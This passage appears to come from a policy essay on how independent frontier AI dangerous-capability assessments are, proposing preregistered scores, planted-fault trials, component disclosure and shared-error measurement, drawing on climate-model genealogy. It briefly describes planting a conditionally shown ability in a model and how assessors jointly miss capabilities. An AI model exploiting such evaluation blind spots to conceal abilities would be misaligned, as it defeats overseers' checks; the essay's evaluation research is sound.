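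Testers could avoid this by each submitting a dated score to a third party, such as the regulator, before seeing anyone else's. They would then compare scores, look for the causes of any gaps and record every correction next to the original figure. In the GSM8K case, the record would have shown Singapore's original 89.9% beside the corrected 96.2%.

Part of this is already accepted practice. The NAAIMES guidance describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators documenting and approving their experiments, and even drafting their reports, before they start work on the model. SecureBio publishes errata when it finds errors or changes its mind. Lodging results before comparing them would add a step to both practices. It costs little money, but a two-day wait is long when the whole assessment has to fit into a week, as SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 did.

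### Planting faults

In a planted-fault trial, an organiser hides known faults and sees which assessors find them. The organiser might remove the only route to a server in a cyber task, put cheating into a transcript, or train a model to show an ability only under certain conditions. Because the organiser knows the right answers, they can measure each assessor's miss rate and how often two assessors miss the same fault.

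Suppose the organiser plants 40 faults and two assessors each miss 10. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 2.5 in common. If they have 7 in common, the correlation between their misses is

(7/40 − 0.25²) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.6

If the misses were unrelated, an overlap of 7 or more would happen only about once in 1,700 trials. Forty cases are therefore enough to detect a large overlap, but too few to measure a small one accurately.

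The results apply only to faults like the planted ones, so an organiser who always removes the route to a server learns only how well assessors find missing routes. Assessors may also look harder if they know that a trial is under way. If the planted fault is a dangerous ability in a model, the model's makers need to keep that version secure. They could plant a harmless ability instead, but it may be easier or harder to detect than a dangerous one.

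Neither the NAAIMES guidance nor SecureBio's published practices include such trials, so for frontier assessments they remain a proposal. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up could organise them. They model it on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, and want it to be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That power would make it harder for assessors to decline a trial, but would also give them a reason to prepare for the kinds of fault the body tends to plant.

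### Publishing what each assessment used

A list of components is the easiest measure, and much of it already exists in some form. SecureBio discloses which evaluations it ran and with which frameworks, scaffolds, tools and settings. It also plans to say which of its tests are private, shared with collaborators or public. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, hosting company, exact code version and all relevant settings, and to keep both the model's and the grader's logs.

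OpenAI wants future standards to require details of the claim being tested, the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation and the validity checks. That list omits who wrote the tasks and the grader used, so two reports could include every item without disclosing that SecureBio wrote the questions for both. Adding the supplier, the grader and the version of each component would take a few lines.

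The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for transparency by default so that others can judge a test's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. AISI says evaluators should still withhold material such as biological or cyber datasets, to prevent misuse and to keep the tests out of training data. A supplier's name or a grader's version will rarely be dangerous in itself, but a developer may learn from it which style of question to train on.

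The list would also help when someone finds a fault later. CAISI reports that because the maintainers of SWE-bench publish logs from its leaderboard, people could check how far a loophole in the projects' version histories had affected earlier results. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and become invalid automatically once a key assumption fails. If an assessment had listed the faulty CyberGym port and its version, the notice that invalidated the port's results could also have triggered a warning on the assessment.

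Brundage and colleagues also propose grading audits on four levels of assurance. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's own claims. They place the best of current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. But the levels describe how deep a single audit goes, so two second-level audits could still use the same benchmark and grader. Only a list of each audit's components would show this overlap.

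### Measuring shared error

Planted cases are artificial, so researchers would also like to know how often assessors have been wrong together about real models. Older models could supply some cases. Suppose four assessors reported that a model could not get through a cyber range, and a tester later got the same model through it with a better scaffold. The four reports were misses, and researchers can check whether the assessors shared a budget limit, scaffold or sandbox.

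This method finds only some errors. If the later tester also fails to find the ability, the model may still have it. Researchers are also more likely to retest models they already suspect, and they need developers to keep old models available.

The overlap between two assessors' findings can be used to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, but the estimate is too low when both assessors tend to find the same kinds of fault and miss the same others. Suppose two assessors search the same test suite separately, and one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. If their searches were independent, the suite would contain about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 faults. Together they have found 14, so about one would remain. The method works worst for assessors who are alike, because their large overlap makes the search look nearly complete even if both have missed other kinds of fault.

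Climate scientists have gone further in measuring such similarity. Dozens of institutes build climate models, and many of these models share parts. *ClimateSet* (2023) points out, for example, that the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmosphere model as Britain's HadGEM3. Yet researchers often average the models' projections as if the models were independent.

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) looked for these relationships in the models' output by comparing how simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time, then grouping the models by similarity. Models from the same institute produced very similar output, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared versions of an atmosphere component. The grouping recovered many of these links from the results alone. Readers of AI assessments would need to do the same when assessors don't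 disclose their components.

In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that most models in the CMIP5 generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. The models were therefore not independent of one another or of the previous generation. The paper argued that this makes any group of models harder to interpret but "largely goes unnoticed". It also found that the new models agreed better with observations than the old ones and that the poorest models had disappeared. Better accuracy and shared ancestry can therefore occur together, as they may have at Apollo when it moved to Inspect.

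Climate models can be alike even when they share no code. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Climate Model Genealogy and Its Relationship to Modelled Climate Properties* (2024) explains that one group may rebuild a component from another group's published results. An AI evaluator who writes new code for someone else's threat model does much the same.

*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023) reconstructed the family tree of 167 climate models and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties. Giving less weight to models with many relatives reduced the difference between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 generations in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and in the effect of clouds. Some of the apparent change between the generations therefore came from which families were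 well represented.

Readers of AI assessments could use the same kind of weighting. If three of five favourable reports rest on SecureBio's questions and the other two on separate methods, the three make up 60% of a simple count, but only a third if reports with a shared basis are counted as one. Readers could also leave out reports that are closely related to others already counted. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) selects a subset of climate models using public information about their structure and shared components, while acknowledging that this loses some information.

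A new generation of tests may not provide an independent check either. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that confirming a CMIP5 result with the newer CMIP6 climate models is a weaker test if institutes have carried over much of their code. Likewise, confirming a result on METR's revised task set is a weaker test if many of the tasks come from the earlier set.

These climate studies measure how similar models are, but similarity doesn't always mean shared error, because all good models should represent well-understood physics in similar ways. Climate researchers can identify shared errors by comparing their models with measurements of the real climate, at least for the past and present. Assessors of frontier AI have no comparable record of which models are dangerous. A model that nobody has misused may be harmless, or no capable attacker may have tried to misuse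 it. After a harmful incident, assessors know they missed a danger, but not how many other dangerous models passed.

Researchers also have too few cases to measure how often assessors miss the same dangers. If three assessors jointly miss 3% of dangers, researchers would need nearly 100 models with known dangers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss. AISI's thirty-odd systems are too few, and some of them may not have been dangerous. Assessors also change their tools every few weeks, so a correlation measured on last year's models may no longer hold.

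Assessors can be grouped by how similar their results are without knowing the right answers, and institutes could try this with data they already have from the 2025 cyber exercise. If Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office released their results task by task, researchers could see whether the three sets are more like one another than like those of a tester using separate software. Someone would still have to solve the challenges in each institute's sandbox and read the transcripts to find out whether the shared failures came from the models or the tests.
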